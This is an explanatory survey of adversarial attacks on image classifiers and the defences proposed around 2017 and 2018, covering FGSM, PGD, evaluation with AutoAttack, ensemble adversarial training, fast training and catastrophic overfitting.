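# Adversarial training, critical-path detection and related defences for image classifiers: the proposals of 2017 and 2018

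## What are adversarial examples, and how is a defence scored?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "truck" or "airplane". A change too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly, often with high confidence. Engineers were already building such classifiers into driverless cars, medical diagnosis and surveillance, so researchers proposed many defences in 2017 and 2018. Some train the classifier on adversarial examples. Others examine which parts of the network an image activates, and flag images that produce an unusual pattern of activation.

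The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried on every network they studied, they found a nearly invisible change that made the network misclassify it. In one test on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51 per cent of the images correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but none after adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation and a one-step method for making such images that was fast enough to use during training.

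### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in total, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The network passes these values through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and the last layer gives one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

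Training relies on a loss, written L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with weights θ gives a low probability to the correct label y of an image x. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that the same procedure, backpropagation, can also measure how the output responds to a change in the input. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

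### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the simplest case, a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the products, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is above zero. Suppose the attacker may move each value by at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. All the small pushes then point the same way, and the score rises by

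ε × m × n

where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of values. Take the 3,072-value image, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit picture. The score shifts by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, although no pixel value moves by more than 8/255. With the signs reversed the score falls by the same amount. An image with a score of 0.5, which logistic regression would read as a 62 per cent probability for the first class, drops to −0.46, or 39 per cent, and the label flips.

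Random noise of the same size has very little effect because the changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the deliberate one. The gap widens for larger images because the deliberate shift grows in proportion to the number of values, n, and the random shift only in proportion to its square root. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the deliberate shift would be about 47 with weights of the same average size.

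Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close enough, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. On that view a single step along the gradient ought to fool them. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry. For a two-class linear model, the formula exactly reproduces the calculation above. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits. People can still read the digits after such a change because the original images are almost pure black and white. A logistic regression model that separated 3s from 7s with a 1.6 per cent error rate got 99 per cent of the altered images wrong. A deeper network, trained on all ten digits, got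 89.4 per cent wrong.

The deep network's failure under a one-step attack supports the linear account but does not settle the matter. Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, reviewed several rival explanations. Tanay and Griffin, for instance, attributed adversarial examples to decision boundaries that lie close to the data and tilt away from it. Ilyas and colleagues attributed them to fragile patterns in the images that predict the label well but mean nothing to a person. Machado and colleagues found no explanation that the whole field accepted.

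### From one step to many

FGSM treats the gradient at the original image as a good guide to everything within the budget. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so several short steps usually do more damage than one long one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, works like this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

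xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

At each step t, the attacker recomputes the gradient at the current image xᵗ and moves every pixel value by α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed region back to its edge. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, four steps in one direction take a pixel value to the limit, and a fifth has no effect. The attacker often starts from a random point inside the region and repeats the run from other points. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, note that the "basic iterative method" of other papers is equivalent to PGD with a limit on each pixel value.

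Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses for each image were close together, without extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find images with significantly higher loss.

Two other attacks of the period search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to reach the wrong class. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear one and steps towards the nearest decision boundary of that approximation.

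### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, a stated set of limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

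An attacker's capabilities are usually expressed as a budget, which limits the size of a change as measured by some norm. The table gives the size of one change under four norms. The change moves each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by 8/255.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this change |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | Largest change to any value | 0.031 |
| l2 | Euclidean distance: the square root of the summed squared changes | 1.74 |
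| l1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 |
| l0 | How many values or pixels change | 3,072 values (1,024 pixels) |

By contrast, an attacker with a small l0 budget can change only a few pixels, but can change them completely. Carlini and colleagues concede that such norms describe real attackers poorly, since nobody outside a laboratory has to respect them. They defend using the norms by arguing that a classifier that fails under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

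Evaluations differ most in what they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the images on one network and uses them against another. This works because different networks make many of the same errors, but its success varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues transferred adversarial images of digits between six models, the receiving model misclassified 2 to 87 per cent of them.

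An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the specific defence. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker should wait until the defence is completely specified and then use any information about it that the threat model allows. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive. An attacker who has all the weights of a classifier but runs ordinary PGD, ignoring the detector in front of it, has not tested the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner wrote new loss functions for such cases, to search for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Adaptation also matters when a defence makes the attacker's gradients misleading without removing the classifier's errors, an effect called gradient masking.

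Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to attackers who don't know about the defence as a bare minimum. They borrow a rule from cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle, by which defenders assume that the attacker knows how the system works and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key.

### Test images and accuracy

Four public image collections recur in this work. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and researchers normally use a version with 1,000 classes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used a main l-infinity budget of 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and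 4/255 for ImageNet. MNIST can have a larger budget than the others because its images are so simple, and results on it are a poor guide to results on the other three.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack then finds changes that make it mislabel 400 of those, clean accuracy is 90 per cent and robust accuracy is 50 per cent. An image counts as a failure if even one change succeeds, however many others fail. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion, so random testing would be far too lenient.

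Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the share of images for which no allowed change causes an error. An attack searches a tiny part of the allowed region, so its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. A stronger attack can therefore lower the figure for the same classifier. Croce and Hein tested 43 classifiers and found an average robust accuracy of 54.84 per cent under a good version of ordinary PGD. The average fell to 48.53 per cent when they used a self-adjusting step size and a different loss.

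AutoAttack incorporates these improvements in a fixed set of four attacks, and has been the standard test since 2020. Two of the attacks are self-adjusting forms of PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that remains informative when the network is extremely confident. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the network's output scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

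Combining attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 79.28 per cent, FAB caused no additional errors. Cross-entropy PGD left a robust accuracy of 39.99 per cent, Square Attack 20.44 per cent, and all four attacks together 18.50 per cent. The classifier's designers had reported 52.4 per cent. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 classifiers without random components. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

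For some classifiers, a mathematical proof also sets a lower limit on robust accuracy by showing that a certain share of the test images has no adversarial example within the budget. One MNIST classifier in Croce and Hein's tests had such a proof for 93.32 per cent of the images. Its designers had measured a robust accuracy of 96.38 per cent, which AutoAttack reduced to 93.96 per cent, so the true value lies between 93.32 and 93.96 per cent. Most classifiers have no useful lower limit. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and its result can still be too high. To allow for this, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists the AutoAttack figure for each defence beside the best known estimate, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

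Detectors need a different score because they separate suspicious images from ordinary ones and need not supply the right label. The common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Suppose three adversarial images receive suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two ordinary images receive 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC applies only to the kind of adversarial image tested, and an attacker who knows the detector may be able to produce images that it ranks as ordinary.

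### Two families and an ambiguous name

Machado and colleagues call a defence proactive if it aims to classify adversarial images correctly, and reactive if it aims to catch them before they reach the classifier. Training on adversarial examples is proactive. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) still call it the most effective empirical defence. Its best-known form is a min-max problem in which the attacker maximises the loss and training minimises that maximum loss.

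Defences that inspect a network's interior are mainly reactive. They work with channels, the separate feature maps that each layer of an image network produces. An early version looked for the "critical data routing path", the weighted channels that are enough to reproduce the network's prediction for one image. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) replaced it with a path that takes less work to extract.

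"Adversarial retraining" is a confusing term because researchers have used it for both proactive and reactive defences. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the heading "Adversarial (Re)training" for methods that add adversarial examples to the training data to make the network more robust, and Silva and Najafirad (2020) use nearly the same label in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*. Carlini and Wagner use "Adversarial Retraining" as the heading for two detectors. Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial images, and Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) covers both uses in a single definition, in which an altered image keeps the label of its original and images that look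 like random noise go into a new class.

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples made against it, with their correct labels. Robust accuracy measures its success. A retrained detector is a classifier, or an added class, trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. It is scored by how many adversarial images it catches and how many false alarms it raises, or by the AUC.

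## Why was training on one-step adversarial examples not enough?

Training on adversarial examples takes the least computation when they are made with FGSM, which needs only one extra gradient per image. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with handwritten digits. For each batch of training images, the program uses the network's current weights to alter some of them, then updates the weights on the mixture of altered and clean images. It makes new examples for each batch because images made against the old weights may no longer fool the network.

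### Training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. Each of their 50 machines processed 32 images at a time and replaced 16 of them with adversarial versions. The loss was a weighted average:

(sum of L over clean images + λ × sum of L over adversarial images) / (16 + 16λ)

With λ set to 0.3, the adversarial half carried 23 per cent of the weight. The researchers drew a new budget for every image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at a single budget resisted only changes of that size.

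For their main experiments they replaced FGSM with a variant that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, y_LL, instead of away from the correct class:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The iterative attacks in the table take many small steps of one kind or the other. The figures are percentages of ImageNet validation images that the network classified correctly.

| Attack | Budget | Standard training | One-step adversarial training |
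|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| One step, towards least likely class | 2/255 | 30.8 | 73.5 |
| One step, towards least likely class | 16/255 | 29.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative, towards least likely class | 2/255 | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Iterative, towards least likely class | 16/255 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Iterative, away from correct class | 2/255 | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| Iterative, away from correct class | 16/255 | 25.9 | 23.2 |

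Training on one-step examples lowered clean accuracy by less than a point and removed most of the effect of the one-step attack. It gave almost no protection against iterative attacks, and in two rows of the results table the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The researchers also tried training on iterative examples, which took a lot of computation and did not help. They suspected that their networks were too small for it.

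Training on one-step examples still seemed to give some protection against transfer attacks, because the iterative attacks that beat it seldom transferred and it seemed able to handle the one-step attacks that transferred more often. Among images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 with perturbations of up to 16/255, a second copy misclassified 56 per cent of those made with FGSM, but only 13 per cent of those made with the iterative least-likely-class attack.

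### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM itself, it correctly classified 76.6 per cent of clean images and 88.7 per cent of FGSM images at 8/255. The attack had made the images easier to classify, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change in such a simple and predictable way that a network can learn to recognise the label from the change. The effect vanished when they used the least-likely-class variant or an iterative attack, so they advised against measuring robustness with any one-step attack that uses the correct label. The digit classifier from 2014 also leaked labels, but only for 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

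Using the correct label may not fully explain the effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes the same effect in networks trained on examples made without the correct label. For some small perturbation budgets, the gradients at the clean and the altered image were slightly negatively correlated. A step along the clean image's gradient can then reduce the loss, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

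### How training weakens its own attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to the fact that the same weights determine both the classifier's predictions and the attack used to train it. Training ought to reduce the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. One-step training reduces only the loss at the single image that the one-step attack returns, and a network can reach a low value in two ways:

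- It is robust. No allowed change causes a high loss, so the attack cannot find one.
- It misleads the attack. Some allowed changes cause a high loss, but the gradient at the original image points elsewhere, and the attack returns a harmless image.

The training loss is equally low for the robust network and the misleading solution, so training does not favour the robust network. Tramèr and colleagues called the misleading solution a degenerate minimum.

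A made-up example with one pixel value shows how small a change in the loss can make FGSM fail. Suppose the loss climbs steadily from 0.1 to 3 as the value moves from eight brightness steps below the original to eight above it, except for a tiny dent at the original value, where the loss briefly falls as the value rises. FGSM uses only the slope inside the dent, so it moves the value down eight steps and gets a loss of 0.1. Moving the value up eight steps would still give a loss of 3. An attacker who first moves a step or two in either direction leaves the dent and can find this change.

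The researchers found this pattern in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained. On 1,000 test images, a one-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3 reached on average 19 per cent of the loss from an iterative attack. On the adversarially trained network it reached 7 per cent. The cosine similarity between the directions of the two attacks (1 means identical, 0 unrelated) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The loss surface had become sharply curved close to the images. The average gradient had risen from 0.10 to 0.17, so the surface had not simply gone flat.

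If the trained network's gradients are misleading, an attacker should do better without them, and this is what happened. At a budget of 16/256, a one-step attack using those gradients gave an error rate of 26.6 per cent, while the same attack computed on an undefended Inception v4 and transferred gave 36.3 per cent. Images made on the trained network were also less effective against other networks, which suggests that training had weakened the attack as well as making the network more resistant to it.

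A second test followed the logic of the dent. The attacker spends half the budget on a random step and the other half on a gradient step from the new position:

x′ = x + (ε/2) · sign(random noise), then x″ = x′ + (ε/2) · sign(∇L at x′)

R+FGSM takes a random step before its gradient step. Its least-likely-class version raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6 to 64.8 per cent with a single gradient computation. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3 per cent, so for this network a random first step was more useful than one along the gradient. On the undefended network, the two-step attack was stronger, as expected.

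### Ensemble adversarial training

To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues used other networks to make some of the adversarial training examples. They took networks that had already been trained in the ordinary way and froze their weights. For each batch, they randomly picked either one of the frozen networks or the network in training, and used it to make one-step adversarial versions of half the images. Changing the weights of the network in training doesn't affect images made with a frozen network, so training can't reduce the loss on those images by weakening the attack and has to make the network classify them correctly.

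One Inception v3 network was trained on adversarial examples made with two frozen networks, and another on examples made with three. A larger network, Inception ResNet v2, used two. Training Inception v3 took about 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 before. Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, but it is useful only if those attacks resemble the ones used in training.

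For the transfer test, they made adversarial images using five attacks on each of three networks that had played no part in training, and on the three combined. The last column below gives the error rate under the most effective of these 20 combinations. All figures are percentages of images misclassified, with an attack budget of 16/256.

| Network | Training | Clean images | White-box one-step attack | Strongest transfer attack |
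|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | One-step | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two frozen networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three frozen networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two frozen networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

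The gain against transfer attacks was clear, though clean accuracy fell slightly. A third frozen network added little, so most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and less from the variety of examples. The gradients also became more informative. For Inception v3, the one-step attack now reached 13 to 18 per cent of the iterative attack's loss instead of 7 per cent, and two gradient steps were again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step.

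The method failed against attackers who had the model's weights. Error rates under white-box iterative attacks and the random-step attack stayed close to those of ordinary one-step training. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that resistance to transfer attacks was a more tractable goal for deployed systems.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

A public contest soon tested that narrower goal. For the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference (now NeurIPS), Google Brain invited teams to submit attacks and defences and ran them against each other. The final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). The organisers used 5,000 unpublished images and perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. Attackers could not query the defences. A defence's score was its average accuracy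 over all the attacks.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3 per cent to the runner-up's 89.9. The test images were easy, and without any attack the network classified 97.9 per cent of them correctly. Its makers then published the weights, which let anyone attack it directly. In the final round the same network, now entered as a baseline, came 56th with an average of 77.3 per cent, and the most effective attack cut its accuracy to 1.9 per cent. Because attackers had access to the weights, the lower score doesn't measure its resistance to pure transfer attacks.

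Many of the better entries were built on ensemble-trained networks. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning entry, which placed a noise-removing network in front of each of four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained, and averaged their outputs. This entry scored 95.3 per cent on average but 11.8 per cent against the attack that most reduced its accuracy. The best worst-case result, 53.6 per cent, came from a team that randomly altered each image before passing it to an ensemble-trained network.

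The winning attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), showed that iterative examples could transfer well, contrary to an assumption behind the earlier optimism. At each step, the attack adds up the gradients so far and follows the sign of the total. This steadies the direction and makes the image less specific to one network. The team applied it to eight networks at once, including three ensemble-trained ones, and fooled the submitted defences 78 per cent of the time on average, compared with 35 per cent for FGSM, the organisers' baseline attack. Tramèr and colleagues had found FGSM to be the strongest of their transfer attacks, so their 27.0 per cent error rate came from a weaker test than attackers could soon produce.

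*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) went further by also varying the input while building the adversarial image. It attacked six targets: the competition's top three defences, the ensemble-trained network, a network with ordinary one-step training and an undefended one. The average success rate across the six was 73.0 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent for the attack that had won the competition. Including the undefended network raises both averages, but defences that relied on ensemble training could no longer depend on transferred images being weak.

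### The return of one-step training

Most researchers who wanted white-box robustness had meanwhile moved to the slower PGD training. One-step training came back when *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that a different random start could make it work. The method starts from a point drawn uniformly from the whole allowed region, takes one FGSM step of 1.25 times the budget, and then clips the perturbation to the budget.

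Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training on R+FGSM with handwritten digits, and their network kept only 18.0 per cent accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The likely reason is that R+FGSM moves each pixel value by half the budget ε in a random direction and then by half the budget along the gradient. The two moves either add up or cancel, so each value changes by −ε, 0 or +ε, and the network is never trained on the changes in between, which a uniform random start includes. Over ten runs on MNIST, Wong and colleagues measured an average robust accuracy of 34.6 per cent with R+FGSM, which varied widely between runs, and 86.2 per cent with a uniform start and a full step.

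On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they tested each network with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's changes | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
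| PGD with seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 |

Given the earlier failures, gradient masking could again have explained the results. Wong and colleagues checked for this on MNIST with a method that computes exactly how many test images have no adversarial example within the budget. At a budget of 0.1, the share was 96.8 per cent for a small network trained with random-start FGSM and 96.7 per cent for one trained with PGD. The method could not handle larger networks. The researchers described one-step training as equally effective as PGD training, but PGD led by more than four points in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The advantage of one-step training was speed. With the same shortcuts for faster training, FGSM took about 6 minutes to reach 45 per cent robust accuracy and PGD took about 17. On ImageNet, 12 hours of FGSM training on four graphics cards gave 43 per cent robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255.

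### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD falls to zero while accuracy under the FGSM attack used in training rises sharply. They suggested testing the model each epoch with a five-step PGD attack on one batch and stopping training when accuracy falls. With this check, FGSM training without a random start reached 38.86 per cent accuracy under PGD.

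Random starts make the collapse less likely but don't prevent it. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than 20 methods, nearly all of them fast, three times each with the same network, schedule and data. On CIFAR-10, the method of Wong and colleagues averaged 43.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. ELLE, a newer method, averaged 32.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 25.3. The best fast methods varied little and reached about 50 per cent, close to the 50.5 per cent of PGD training with averaged weights. But NuAT, the best of them on CIFAR-10, reached only 14.4 per cent on CIFAR-100, where others reached 26. *SORA* (2026) groups many of the proposed remedies by strategy, such as more random noise at the start, extra penalties in the loss, or a step size that adapts during training.

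Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, look for the cause inside the network. They compare the collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. They suggest that the changes FGSM makes to images come to contain a faint pattern for each class, and that the network learns to recognise the class from this pattern, which closely resembles label leaking. To test this explanation, they added a term to the training loss that pushed each change away from the average change for its class. At a budget of 16/255, training with random-start FGSM gave a final accuracy under 50-step PGD of 0 per cent without the term and 21 per cent with it. They also propose penalising weights that lie far from the average of their layer.

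*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why training doesn't reverse the collapse. Pan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches, the current ones and a running average dominated by roughly the last 2,000 batches. Between two saves, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while their clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 per cent. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD stayed between 44 and 46 per cent throughout.

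Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, making new FGSM examples at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its starting level along the whole path, but robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Because the loss hardly changes in that direction, its gradient does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones. By the end, accuracy under three-step PGD had risen to 86 per cent, even though the ten-step attack succeeded. These results show the formation of the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017. The two explanations from 2026 are compatible, since Zhao and colleagues describe what the collapsed network responds to and Pan describes how the weights reach the collapsed state.

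Pan's remedy is to fall back on the averaged weights when training starts to collapse. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average. Healthy runs never dropped more than 6.5 points, and every observed collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6. The method is sensitive to timing. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.6 per cent. A threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later, when the collapse had already damaged the average, and the run ended at 7.9 per cent.

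The reset doesn't stop plain FGSM training from failing, because there the average eventually drifts as well. Pan therefore combined it with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and the altered image. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of this method collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, level with weight-averaged PGD training, and took about half the time. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.15 per cent, compared with 26.90 per cent for that PGD baseline, but the reset never triggered there, so the gain came from the penalties.

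There is little evidence that the reset itself prevents collapse. Only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs triggered the reset, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. In another run the network lost its robustness on the test images while its accuracy on the held-out images stayed high, so a reset based on the held-out images would not have detected the loss.

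## How does min-max adversarial training work, and how robust are the results?

A network trained on one-step examples can reach a low loss by making the attack ineffective, without becoming robust. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues first defined what a robust classifier should achieve against every attack within the budget, then looked for a training attack strong enough to approach that goal. Their method, PGD training, became the standard form of adversarial training, and the best current defences still build on it.

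### The objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues minimise the average of the highest loss that an attacker can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of allowed changes, δ is one of them, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. With an l-infinity budget, S contains every δ that changes each pixel value by at most ε. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's.

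Ordinary training and min-max training can lead to different networks. Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.1 on clean images and 3 on the worst allowed versions of them, while network B has average losses of 0.4 and 0.9. A has the lower loss under the ordinary training objective, but B has the lower loss under the min-max objective.

With cross-entropy, a loss below 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that the correct label has a probability above one half, so the prediction is right. If the inner maximum, which is the highest loss in the allowed region, is below 0.693, no change within the budget can fool the network, even one made by an attack not yet invented. This maximum is hard to find because the loss has many separate peaks in the allowed region, which for a small colour image with 3,072 values is a box with 2³⁰⁷² corners.

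The min-max formula had precedents. Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied them from 1939. According to *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021), Huang and colleagues had already defined a min-max problem for training neural networks in 2015, and Shaham and colleagues had treated it as robust optimisation. Both groups used one-step attacks. Shaham and colleagues reported 70 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.7 but tested only with FGSM. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could really have kept 70 per cent accuracy at that budget.

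### One training step

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, one step of PGD training goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of training images with their labels.
2. It moves each image to a random point in the allowed region.
3. It holds the weights fixed and attacks each image with seven PGD steps of 2/255.
4. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels.
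5. It moves the weights a small distance against that gradient and discards the altered images.

For MNIST, the budget was 0.3 and the attack took 40 steps of 0.01. The loss is computed only on altered images, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had mixed them with clean ones. One random start per image is enough during training because each image gets a new start every time it is used. With seven attack steps, each weight update requires eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

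### Danskin's theorem

The fourth step treats the altered images as ordinary data. This shortcut needs justification because the worst change depends on the weights, and a small update to them may make a different change the worst one. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, a 1966 result in optimisation.

Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image after the change δ, and φ(θ) for the highest value of g over all allowed changes. The theorem assumes that the allowed region is closed and bounded, and that g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. If exactly one change δ* gives the highest loss, then

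∇φ(θ) = ∇θ g(θ, δ*)

The program can find the worst change to the image, δ*, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss with respect to the weights alone. It can ignore how δ* shifts as the weights change because, at a maximum, a small move in any allowed direction does not increase the loss to first order.

The formula holds in a small example. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. For each θ, g is largest at δ = θ, so its maximum over δ is φ(θ) = θ²/2. At θ = 0.6, the slope of φ is 0.6. Holding δ at 0.6 and differentiating g with respect to θ gives δ, which is also 0.6.

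### Where the conditions fail

Real networks do not meet these conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the loss has kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because the kinks occupy a vanishingly small part of the space, so training should almost never land on one.

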